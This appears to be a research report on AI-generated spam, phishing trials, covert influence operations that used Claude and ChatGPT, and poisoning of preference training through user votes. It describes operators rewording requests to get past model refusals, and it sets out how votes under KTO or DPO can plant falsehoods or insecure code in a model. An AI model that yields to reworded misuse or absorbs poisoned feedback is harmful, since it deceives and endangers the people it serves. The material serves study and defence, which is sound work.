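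Detectors can overcount machine-written text. Many look for predictable words and for sentences of similar length and structure, according to the security company LevelBlue. Human writing can show the same pattern, for example in a stiff business letter or a draft that its writer ran through a grammar tool. The false-positive rate may also have risen since 2022 if people have picked up phrases from chatbots.

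Detectors can also undercount machine-written spam, because a spammer may edit the text, ask for a casual tone or use a newer model than the detector has seen. Barracuda's collection contains only emails that its systems caught, so it underrepresents machine-written spam if such spam gets past filters more often than other spam.

Machine-written text is not a reliable sign of spam. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* points out that most AI-generated content isn't malicious, since people now use models for all kinds of ordinary writing. In tests that Teesside University describes, Yahoo marked 58–66% of legitimate AI-generated emails as spam. A filter that treated machine authorship as proof of spam would routinely make the same mistake.

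A detector's results are even harder to interpret for web pages and reviews. Barracuda started with email it already considered unwanted and then checked whether a person or a machine had written it. A random sample of web pages includes recipes, product descriptions, fake news networks and much else, so the share written by machines would be a poor measure of how much of the web is spam. To measure spam, someone would first have to decide which pages exist only to attract clicks or mislead search engines, and people disagree about that.

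### Do machine-written messages deceive people better?

Researchers have tested the use of language models for spam mainly with phishing, in which a sender poses as someone trustworthy to obtain a password, money or access to a system. Many organisations already send their staff imitation phishing emails as training and can count how many click. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person.

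*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) compared three kinds of phishing email in an early trial with 112 people. The click rates were 19–28% for generic emails, 30–44% for emails written by GPT-4, and 69–79% for emails that skilled people wrote using a set of persuasion rules.

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues ran another trial with newer models, and this time automated emails did as well as those written by human experts. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. The control group received the text of a real spam email, toned down until email programs accepted it, and 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for a fully automated system that searched the web for information about each person and then wrote to them,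 and 56% for the same system with people checking its work. Automated emails cost about four cents each, while the researchers needed 34 minutes to do the same job by hand.

The trial was too small to show that the model and the experts were equally effective. With about 25 people in each group, 54% means 13 or 14 clicks, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 35% and 71%. The experts had also written one email to suit a wide range of research interests, while the automated system could mention a person's own projects. A formatting fault affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received the faulty emails clicked. Of the other 13 recipients, five clicked, or 38%.

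The model did less well in a much larger trial. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular security training. Models running on the researchers' own hardware read the first five search results for an employee's email address, compiled a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote the email, for less than three cents per email. A senior researcher did the same for 100 people, with seven minutes for each.

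| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Using a model to write the generic email did not make it more successful. Personalised emails did much better, and those personalised by the human researcher were more than twice as successful as those personalised by the model. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails.

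Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalising phishing emails with a language model almost tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the effect of personalisation, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online. Some employees with a public profile also received generic emails, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the subgroup and the email. These subgroups were small, but their click rates suggest that people with public profiles may be more likely to click on any phishing email.

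Giving the model more information about a person did not make its emails more persuasive. Employees with short or medium-length profiles clicked on about 12% of the personalised emails, and those with the longest profiles clicked on far fewer. With a lot of material, the model tended to paraphrase and stray from the specific facts that would have made the email convincing.

Other features of the trial affected the absolute click rates. The university had warned its staff that an exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rates. The researchers had also arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter, which a criminal could not do. Rates also vary widely between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier trial with 36,699 people in which click rates for model-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies. Comparing click rates from separate trials is therefore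 a poor way to judge which model or method is better.

Some studies ask people how they would respond to phishing messages instead of measuring clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) did this with participants who knew that the messages were simulated. Their answers can show which messages seem convincing, but people are more alert when reading a survey than when clearing an inbox.

Such phishing can be profitable at a 54% click rate but may lose money at 10%. Heiding and colleagues estimate income per email by multiplying an average haul of $136 by the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to a payment. They lacked good data on how often clicks lead to payments, so they used rates from legitimate online marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. At a 54% click rate, an automated email then brings in about $1.72 and costs about nine cents, including a minute of labour at $2.25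 an hour. They put the cost of building the system at $16,120, so a criminal would need 9,878 targets to recover it. At the 10% click rate from the German trial, income drops to 32 cents per email and the break-even point rises to about 69,000 targets. If only 0.6% of those clicks led to a payment, which is the lowest rate they consider, emails would lose money on average.

### Volume, quality and targeting

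So far, AI has mainly changed how well spam is written. Wei Hao, lead author of the Columbia study, says attackers mainly use AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies" (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). Barracuda found no significant difference in urgency between AI-written and human-written emails. Asaf Cidon, a professor who worked on the study, doesn't think AI spam is a cause for worry as long as it remains text-based (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

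There is little evidence that language models have increased the volume of spam. The 51% is a share, so it could reflect existing spammers switching tools without sending more. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing incidents more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT. Cheaper writing also gives spammers little reason to send more. If sending a message costs a cent and writing it costs a small fraction of a cent, cutting the writing cost barely reduces the cost of a larger campaign.

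Spam has the most room to improve in its targeting. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real spear-phishing emails with emails that models wrote using people's public social media posts. Other models rated 8.6% of the real emails as personalised, compared with 75–92% of the model-written ones. According to the study, most of this advantage came from the social media material and less from fluent writing. Real attackers could use the same material, but AkiraBot's operator used only a sentence or two about each business, which was enough to make every message different.

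## How are language models used for disinformation, and does it work?

Language models make it easy for propagandists, like spammers, to produce many versions of a text. An influence operation also needs supposed writers for the text, accounts to post it, and often a report for the client or superior who is paying. Models now help with all of these tasks. But few real people have read the output of most operations that companies have exposed. The operations that did reach the public usually had another way to reach readers or listeners, such as a radio station or an editor willing to publish an unknown writer.

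### The jobs models do

The most obvious use of language models for disinformation is to write it. In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used its Claude models. One operator in Bangladesh ran a program named "fake_news_3.py", which requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

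Other operators start from real news. The fake news site Malaysia Pulse collected genuine Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published it under invented bylines. It also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets but removed the outlets' names, so the articles passed for independent local journalism.

Propagandists also use models for translation. Three accounts working for Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude to turn government bulletins into posts in six languages, including Urdu and Malay, and planned to cover 20. Propagandists previously had to use translators or accept clumsy text.

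An operator in Kenya used Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The operator also used the same template to advertise retail brands. People whom Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, carried out a more elaborate impersonation. They had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts from a cloned account.

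Running fake accounts depends more on code than on prose. Social networks look for new accounts that suddenly post a lot, so an operator may first "warm up" an account with harmless activity. Claude helped build software that warmed up accounts and regularly changed their IP addresses.

Some of the work is administrative. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also had it score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

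People still do much of the work in influence operations. OpenAI exposed its first group of these operations in 2024, and none had relied on AI-generated material alone. Ben Nimmo, who investigates them for OpenAI, said then that AI could increase volume and improve translation but did not solve the main problem, distribution. "You can generate the content," he told reporters, but without a credible way to put it in front of people "you're going to struggle" (Michigan Public, 2024).

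### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) introduced the usual way of rating distribution, which sorts influence operations into six categories by how far their messages travel from where the operators planted them.

| Category | What has happened | An example from before language models were common |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign in 2017 generated 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was over within hours |
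| Two | The message reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any | A pro-Chinese network posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted |
| Three | The message reaches new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before news media covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian website |
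| Five | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters called a Syrian rescue group "fake", a claim that the Kremlin had spread |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Senior Democratic Party staff resigned after Russia hacked and leaked the party's emails in 2016 |

The scale measures potential impact. Nimmo reasoned that investigators can't measure changes in opinion while an operation is running, but they can see which communities its content has reached. Hostile coverage counts as spread because it introduces the message to new people. An operation can move down the scale as it loses its audience.

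A high category doesn't prove that an operation succeeded. In May 2016 Russian operatives organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told people attending one of them to feel free to bring firearms. This made the operation Category Six. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and an estimated 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo points out that nobody can tell whether the operatives were pleased without knowing what they wanted.

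Companies also apply the scale loosely. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that carried them. That is closer to Category Two by Nimmo's definition. The Central African operation was rated Category Four for daily broadcasts on a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, had created, and for some coverage in local news outlets. A difference of one category between two operations may therefore reflect the raters' judgement more than the size of the audience.

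### Fake newsrooms with few readers

The largest operation for mass-producing text in Anthropic's report ran about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operators registered the sites' domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, gave each site invented journalists and a matching account on X, and added more than 250 accounts to comment on the articles.

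The prompts followed a fixed format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, so that software could publish the results. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and others by rewriting real journalism. The network sometimes gave a single story opposite political slants for different audiences, and it added politics to stories that had none. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

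The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and it rated the operation Category Two. Anthropic thinks the agency was selling influence to whoever paid, because its political positions shifted. It suspects one or more clients had an interest in the Congo conflict, but could not identify the clients. Only 318 articles, under 4% of the total, were about Congo, so the rest may have served other clients or made the sites look like real newspapers.

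Generating all 8,913 articles would cost about $20 at the GPT-5.6 Luna prices used earlier for spam, assuming each article needed 2,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. LKM used Claude, and its actual bill is unknown, but an agency could afford to publish thousands of unread articles if one client paid for a few of them. The operators also designed the articles to raise the sites' rankings in search engines, a purpose that did not depend on people reading them. Chatbots that search the web may also repeat false stories.

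The Malaysian platform was more ambitious. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, which it says sold access to the platform. The operator used Claude to combine census data with millions of voter records and to plan messages around race, religion and royalty for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude also helped build the system that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic gives no evidence that the prime minister knew of the request.

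Claude sometimes refused all or part of the operator's requests. It identified one invented dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operator then negotiated sanitised wording and kept building towards the same capability. A request to sort voters by constituency sounds much like a request for ordinary campaign software, so users can fairly easily get round a refusal that depends on incriminating words.

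Refusals can still limit the damage. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. After Claude refused, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources, which were still false but no longer directed the security forces to a particular person.

The Malaysian platform also reached only Category Two. Its dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official, but those numbers came from the operator's own tools, and the platform's services included inflating such numbers. A client could therefore learn little about voters from them.

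### Outlets that already had an audience

Russian state media had no difficulty finding an audience. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users produced material for outlets including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian-language and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles. Related outlets then repeated the stories so that each seemed to confirm the others. The same person spread invented and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

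Another user, an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet, had Claude write screen captions, headlines and voice-over scripts for live television, and at least one piece went on air. In one of the state-media cases, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach in its nine cases came through state media. But an outlet's total audience is much larger than the audience for any one item. One matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views, and Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

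At these desks, Claude let one employee do work that would normally need a team of trained editors. The Russian state supplied the audience, the political line and the broadcasting equipment. Sputnik would have reached the same listeners without Claude, though perhaps with fewer stories in fewer languages. Claude also wrote or rewrote the articles for the French agency's network, but few people read them.

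### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported two more cases in October 2026. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", was rated Category Five and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", Category Four. OpenAI had not previously reported an operation as high as Category Five.

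Dark Clark aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators worked from Russia behind an invented manager, Mia Clark, who appeared to run the Social Research Center, a research group that presented itself as a platform about India's relations with Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the operators hired and paid local researchers, and that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the group. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of this was the researchers' original work and that they apparently did not know their employer was Russian.

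The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. But Antoniuk says that ChatGPT also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply, which the government denied.

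The best-known episode required little more than email. The operators posed as education officials in Lima and told Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted. The operators reported that some schools obeyed and sent photographs. If that is true, the hoax produced the kind of concrete action that belongs in Category Six. But OpenAI found that the operators exaggerated their successes and claimed credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence.

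ChatGPT probably saved the Russian operators time, and it may have helped them impress their superior. The wide reach came from forged identities, paid staff, and newspapers that printed the stories. The Category Five rating is therefore weak evidence that language models make propaganda more effective, and Russian operatives had already reached Category Six in 2016 without one.

The model played a larger part in the Bogus Bylines operation. Its operators, who appeared to be in Iran, invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to prepare pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names, published by roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

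The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies, and Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the commenting only Category Two. The articles, written with the same model for the same campaign, did better largely because established outlets published them, though they also differed from the comments in length and style.

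Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This qualifies Nimmo's view from 2024. A model can't supply an audience, but fluent English can help an unknown writer get published by an outlet that has one. Some of the outlets didn't review submissions before publication, including the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where one persona posted.

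### What experiments show about persuasion

Company investigators see what operators write but rarely learn whether it changed anyone's mind. Experiments can measure this by comparing people who receive a message with people who don't.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3 in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had the model write new articles with the same main claims. They gave it a sentence or two from each original, along with three other propaganda articles as examples of style. Then they surveyed 8,221 Americans. Of those who had read nothing on a subject, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim about it, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read one by GPT-3.

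The human-written propaganda raised agreement by 23 percentage points and the GPT-3 version by 19. GPT-3's articles were more persuasive when a person improved the prompt or removed the weaker articles, and under some conditions they matched the human-written propaganda. GPT-3 was already an old model when the results appeared, so they are now useful mainly as a lower bound on what a propagandist can generate.

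Later experiments tested persuasion in conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those whom a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

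A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions about 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by as much as 51%, and the choice of prompt increased it by as much as 27%. The most persuasive setup moved people by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed.

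Personalising the arguments increased their persuasive effect by less than a point. In phishing, by contrast, a personal detail can make a fake sender believable. The persuasiveness of a political argument seems to depend more on how much information it contains. The models persuaded best when they packed in factual claims, but their accuracy fell. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A propagandist would hardly mind this, but an honest campaign might spread falsehoods by choosing the most persuasive chatbot.

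Opinions about candidates can be harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

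In these experiments, researchers showed people the messages. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues's *Generative propaganda* (2025) instead examines DC Weekly, a working propaganda site that had ties to Russia and posed as an American news outlet. The site began using GPT-3 in September 2023 to rewrite articles from elsewhere, which became obvious when fragments of its prompts appeared in published stories.

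After the change, the site's daily output more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers also showed articles from before and after the change to 880 Americans and found that the newer ones were about as persuasive and credible as the older ones. The model thus allowed the site to publish more without an obvious loss of quality, though other changes in the same period, such as more money or staff, may have contributed. The comparison also doesn't show how many people came across the articles on their own, or what they believed afterwards.

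### Why persuasive text can have little effect

In experiments, researchers pay people to read an article or talk with a chatbot, but propagandists have to find readers, and most people scroll past their material.

The Sputnik Moldova post had about 2,000 views. If 2,000 people read it closely and reacted like the participants who read GPT-3's articles, about 380 more of them would agree with its claim immediately afterwards. If only one in ten read it properly, the number would be 38. Even 38 is probably too high for a state-media channel, because many of its followers already agree with it. For a fake newspaper with almost no readers, the number is close to zero however well the model writes.

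In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of persuading voters with chatbots, including the cost of finding an audience. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. They then simulated a real campaign and estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. But they found that traditional methods were much easier to expand, since a campaign can buy more advertising but can't easily get millions of people to chat with its bot.

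Other features of experiments make the effects larger than they would be for an ordinary reader. The survey with GPT-3's articles asked people for their views right after they had read one side, before anyone had contradicted it. Several of the claims concerned foreign affairs on which few Americans have firm opinions, such as the effect of sanctions on medical supplies in Syria. The American election experiment found that voters who have heard about a candidate for years are harder to persuade.

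Low engagement doesn't prove that an operation had no effect, because many people read without liking or replying. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess digital influence rigorously only by measuring how behaviour changed and comparing it with what would probably have happened without the operation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratings track spread, so they can't provide that comparison. View counts can also overstate an operation's influence. The videos of Newstop Africa, a brand in a Russian-linked operation, had about 255,000 views on YouTube by August 2025, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had shared them elsewhere or that the media had cited them.

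The Breakout Scale is a poor measure of operations that never sought a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes adding measures for individual conversations and for fake members who slowly become part of a community. For example, Anthropic rated the whole MEK-linked operation Category Two, even though people inside Iran were discussing politics with the cloned activist's account, believing they were talking to a man they knew. The operators analysed about 52,000 messages from such conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. Given Iran's treatment of dissidents, a leak of those files could be more dangerous than thousands of unread articles.

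This operation is also the most similar to the conversational experiments, but participants in those studies had agreed to talk with a chatbot, while the activist's contacts, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that AI was involved. Trust in a friend might make the model's arguments more persuasive, but it might matter little if the friend suddenly started to sound like party campaign material. None of the experiments above tested this kind of deception.

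### The operations that companies miss

Company reports cover only the operations that investigators caught and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and are not typical of misuse. The reports also include campaigns with small audiences. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese-origin campaign that tried to turn Americans against new data centres, and links it to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI rated the campaign only Category One but thought it significant because it showed which stories the operators were testing.

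Providers also miss operations that use their own models. Anthropic found the Central African account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence abroad. The group had obtained invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions under a Western name and traced them to a local organiser for Politology, the successor to Wagner's influence network. Its *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that each subscription cost a little over €20 a month. Such a subscription looks like any other customer's. The Kenyan case also began with a tip, from OpenAI, so at least two of Anthropic's nine investigations started with outside information.

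An operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware is even harder to find, because no provider sees the prompts. Investigators have to work from the published text, and a careful operator will leave fewer clues in it than DC Weekly did.

It isn't clear whether the exposed cases make influence operations look weaker or stronger than they are. Skilled operators may reach many people and stay hidden, so the exposed cases could be the clumsy ones. But a successful operation attracts journalists and fact-checkers, while hundreds of tiny failures may go unnoticed.

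Early detection can reduce an operation's reach as well. Anthropic says it stopped the French agency's network before it could build a genuine audience, but this probably explains only part of the low engagement. The network was publishing by September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the sites had at least two and a half months to find readers. Account bans also leave existing articles online, and an operator can move to another model.

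Comparisons between exposed operations are somewhat more reliable than their average reach. Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This result follows partly from how the Breakout Scale is defined, because mainstream media coverage raises an operation to Category Four. The contrast between Bogus Bylines' articles and its comments supports the same conclusion, but even in that case nobody measured what the articles' readers believed afterwards.

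## How can dishonest feedback change a model?

Unlike spam and propaganda, dishonest feedback can alter the model itself if a company trains on it. In experiments, a few hundred dishonest votes have changed which statements a small model picks in a multiple-choice test and how safely it writes code. The votes have had much less effect on the model's factual answers to ordinary questions.

### From the thumbs button to the parameters

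When a user presses thumbs up, the application typically stores the prompt, the answer and the vote. The vote affects the model only if someone adds it to a training set. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) observe that providers periodically update their models with feedback from ordinary users as well as paid raters, and cite OpenAI's account of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. During training, a program processes the stored examples in small batches. For each batch, it calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model's probabilities conflict with the votes, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. The company then tests the new version and releases it to everyone.

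Every answer comes from the same parameters, so an adjustment that makes one answer more likely also affects answers to similar prompts. Honest ratings on a few thousand conversations can therefore improve replies to questions that nobody has rated, and the effects of dishonest ratings can spread in the same way. The training program receives only a label, so it can't distinguish an attacker's thumbs up from a grateful customer's.

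Votes can change a language model directly or indirectly. In the older method, reinforcement learning with a reward model, votes change the reward model's scores, which are then used to train the language model. Companies often use an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) for the reinforcement learning. Newer methods such as DPO and KTO skip the separate reward model and use votes to adjust the language model directly. Some training uses no votes, for example when the reward depends on whether a program passes its tests, so dishonest ratings can't affect that training.

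### What DPO does with a pair of answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. It needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label that shows which one a person preferred. For a single pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( β [ r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ] )

where r(x, y) = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

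| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The prompt |
| y_w and y_l | The preferred ("winning") answer and the rejected ("losing") answer |
| π_θ(y \| x) | The probability that the model in training, whose parameters are θ, gives answer y to prompt x |
| π_ref(y \| x) | The same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this round of training |
| r(x, y) | The log-ratio, which is zero if the answer's probability hasn't changed, positive if it has risen and negative if it has fallen |
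| β | A positive number that controls how far the model drifts from the reference model |
| σ(z) | The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |
| log | The natural logarithm |

The training program minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs in the dataset.

The formula comes from the older method, in which the company looks for the model with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty of β times its drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem, in which the reward for an answer equals β r(x, y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice, gives the probability of preferring one answer to the other as σ of the difference between their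 rewards. Combining these results gives the DPO loss, which needs no separate reward model.

Suppose an attacker has labelled a false answer as the winner and a true one as the loser, and β is 0.1. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero:

−log σ(0.1 × (0 − 0)) = −log 0.5 = 0.693

Training then raises the false answer's log-ratio by 2 and lowers the true answer's by 2:

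−log σ(0.1 × (2 − (−2))) = −log σ(0.4) = 0.513

The loss has fallen, so by this measure the model has improved. A log-ratio of 2 means that the false answer is now e², or about 7.4, times as probable as before. If it started at 1%, it is now at 7.4%, while a true answer that started at 60% has dropped to about 8%. Further training on this pair would move the model in the same direction. Rafailov and colleagues show that the weight of each update shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label, but here it has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

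The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it would also be 0.513 if the false answer's log-ratio fell by 1 and the true answer's fell by 5. The model would then favor the false answer over the true one more strongly than before, but it would give the false answer only 37% as often, because the lost probability would have moved to other answers. A poisoned model can therefore do badly on a two-choice test and still rarely state the falsehood unprompted.

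### What KTO does with a single vote

A thumbs button usually yields one vote on one answer, with no rejected answer to compare. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for this kind of data. The letters stand for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Hillel and colleagues write its loss for a single vote as:

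loss = 1 − σ( f β [ r(x, y) − z₀(x) ] )

f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The reference point z₀(x) is the average log-ratio over the model's current answers to the prompt. This average is called the KL divergence and is a standard measure of drift. The other symbols mean the same as in DPO. The full method also lets the company weight good and bad answers differently, which this formula leaves out.

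With β at 0.1, the loss for a vote starts at 0.5. An attacker can give a thumbs up to a false answer, a thumbs down to the true one, or both. If z₀ stays near zero, the loss for the thumbs up drops to 0.45 when the false answer's log-ratio rises to 2, and the loss for the thumbs down drops by the same amount when the true answer's log-ratio falls to −2.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also worked with very uneven data, matching DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers. KTO therefore suits a company that has many votes and few careful comparisons. It also makes an attacker's work easier, since pressing a button takes much less effort than writing a pair of answers.

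### An attack that uses only prompts and votes

Most research on poisoned feedback has assumed that the attacker can write or edit training examples. Hillel and colleagues assumed that the attacker is an ordinary user, who can type prompts and vote on the answers but can't choose the answers' wording.

An attacker who wants to teach a model a falsehood through feedback has to get the model to produce it before voting for it. If the model already produces it nearly every time, training can do little to make it more likely. The attacker therefore needs a prompt that gets the false answer in some attempts and a harmless one in others, and then votes for the false answers and against the harmless ones. The prompt should also resemble the question that other people will ask later, so that the training affects the answers they get.

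Models were easy to prompt into giving the false answer. GPT-5 gave it in 43% of attempts, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr-7B-beta in 68%. The researchers didn't train GPT-5, so its result shows only that a user could have collected false answers from a strong model and voted for them.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and they cross-checked the results on Qwen. Of the 2,000 training examples, one in ten was poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. A script assigned the votes, and the researchers trained with KTO except where the table lists another method.

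| False or harmful output | What the attacker could do | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Add finished training examples | 97% | 93% |
| Claims about an invented animal | Prompt and vote | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | No carry-over |
| Fake financial news | Prompt and vote | 80.7%, up from 34% | No carry-over |
| Insecure code | Prompt and vote | 53% | 60% |
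| Claims about an invented animal, with DPO | Prompt and vote | 11% | 5% |

The first row is a deliberate upper limit. It shows that preference tuning can teach a model new "facts", although many people thought it mainly changed tone and manners. For the invented animal, the success rate was 51% when the attacker's prompts left out the test question and 65% when they included it. The insecure code turned off the check that a program is connected to the website it asked for, which would let someone else intercept the data.

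The model scored 62.9% on a short test of general knowledge after the direct injection, compared with 63.2% before it. A company that checked only such scores would not have noticed a problem.

One person could easily produce two hundred poisoned examples. At half a minute per vote, this would take less than two hours if every vote went into training. If the company used only one vote in a hundred, the attacker would have to cast 20,000, which would call for a script and many accounts. The experiment did not include this selection or any filtering of the votes.

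### Choosing a falsehood and volunteering one

The multiple-choice results are weaker than they look. Each question offered one harmless statement and one false one, so random guessing would pick the falsehood half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% is large, but it leaves the model about as likely to be right as wrong. The attack removed a strong preference for the correct answer without creating an equally strong preference for the false one. The results of 65% and 80.7% are clearly above chance, but the model already picked false financial headlines 34% of the time before the poisoning.

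People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked open questions, such as what the invented animal was, the poisoned model gave its original answers. They tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, and the false facts still didn't carry over to open questions. With 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues expect the rate to keep rising with more poisoned data, but they are extrapolating from a preliminary experiment. A single user is also unlikely to be able to supply half of a company's feedback.

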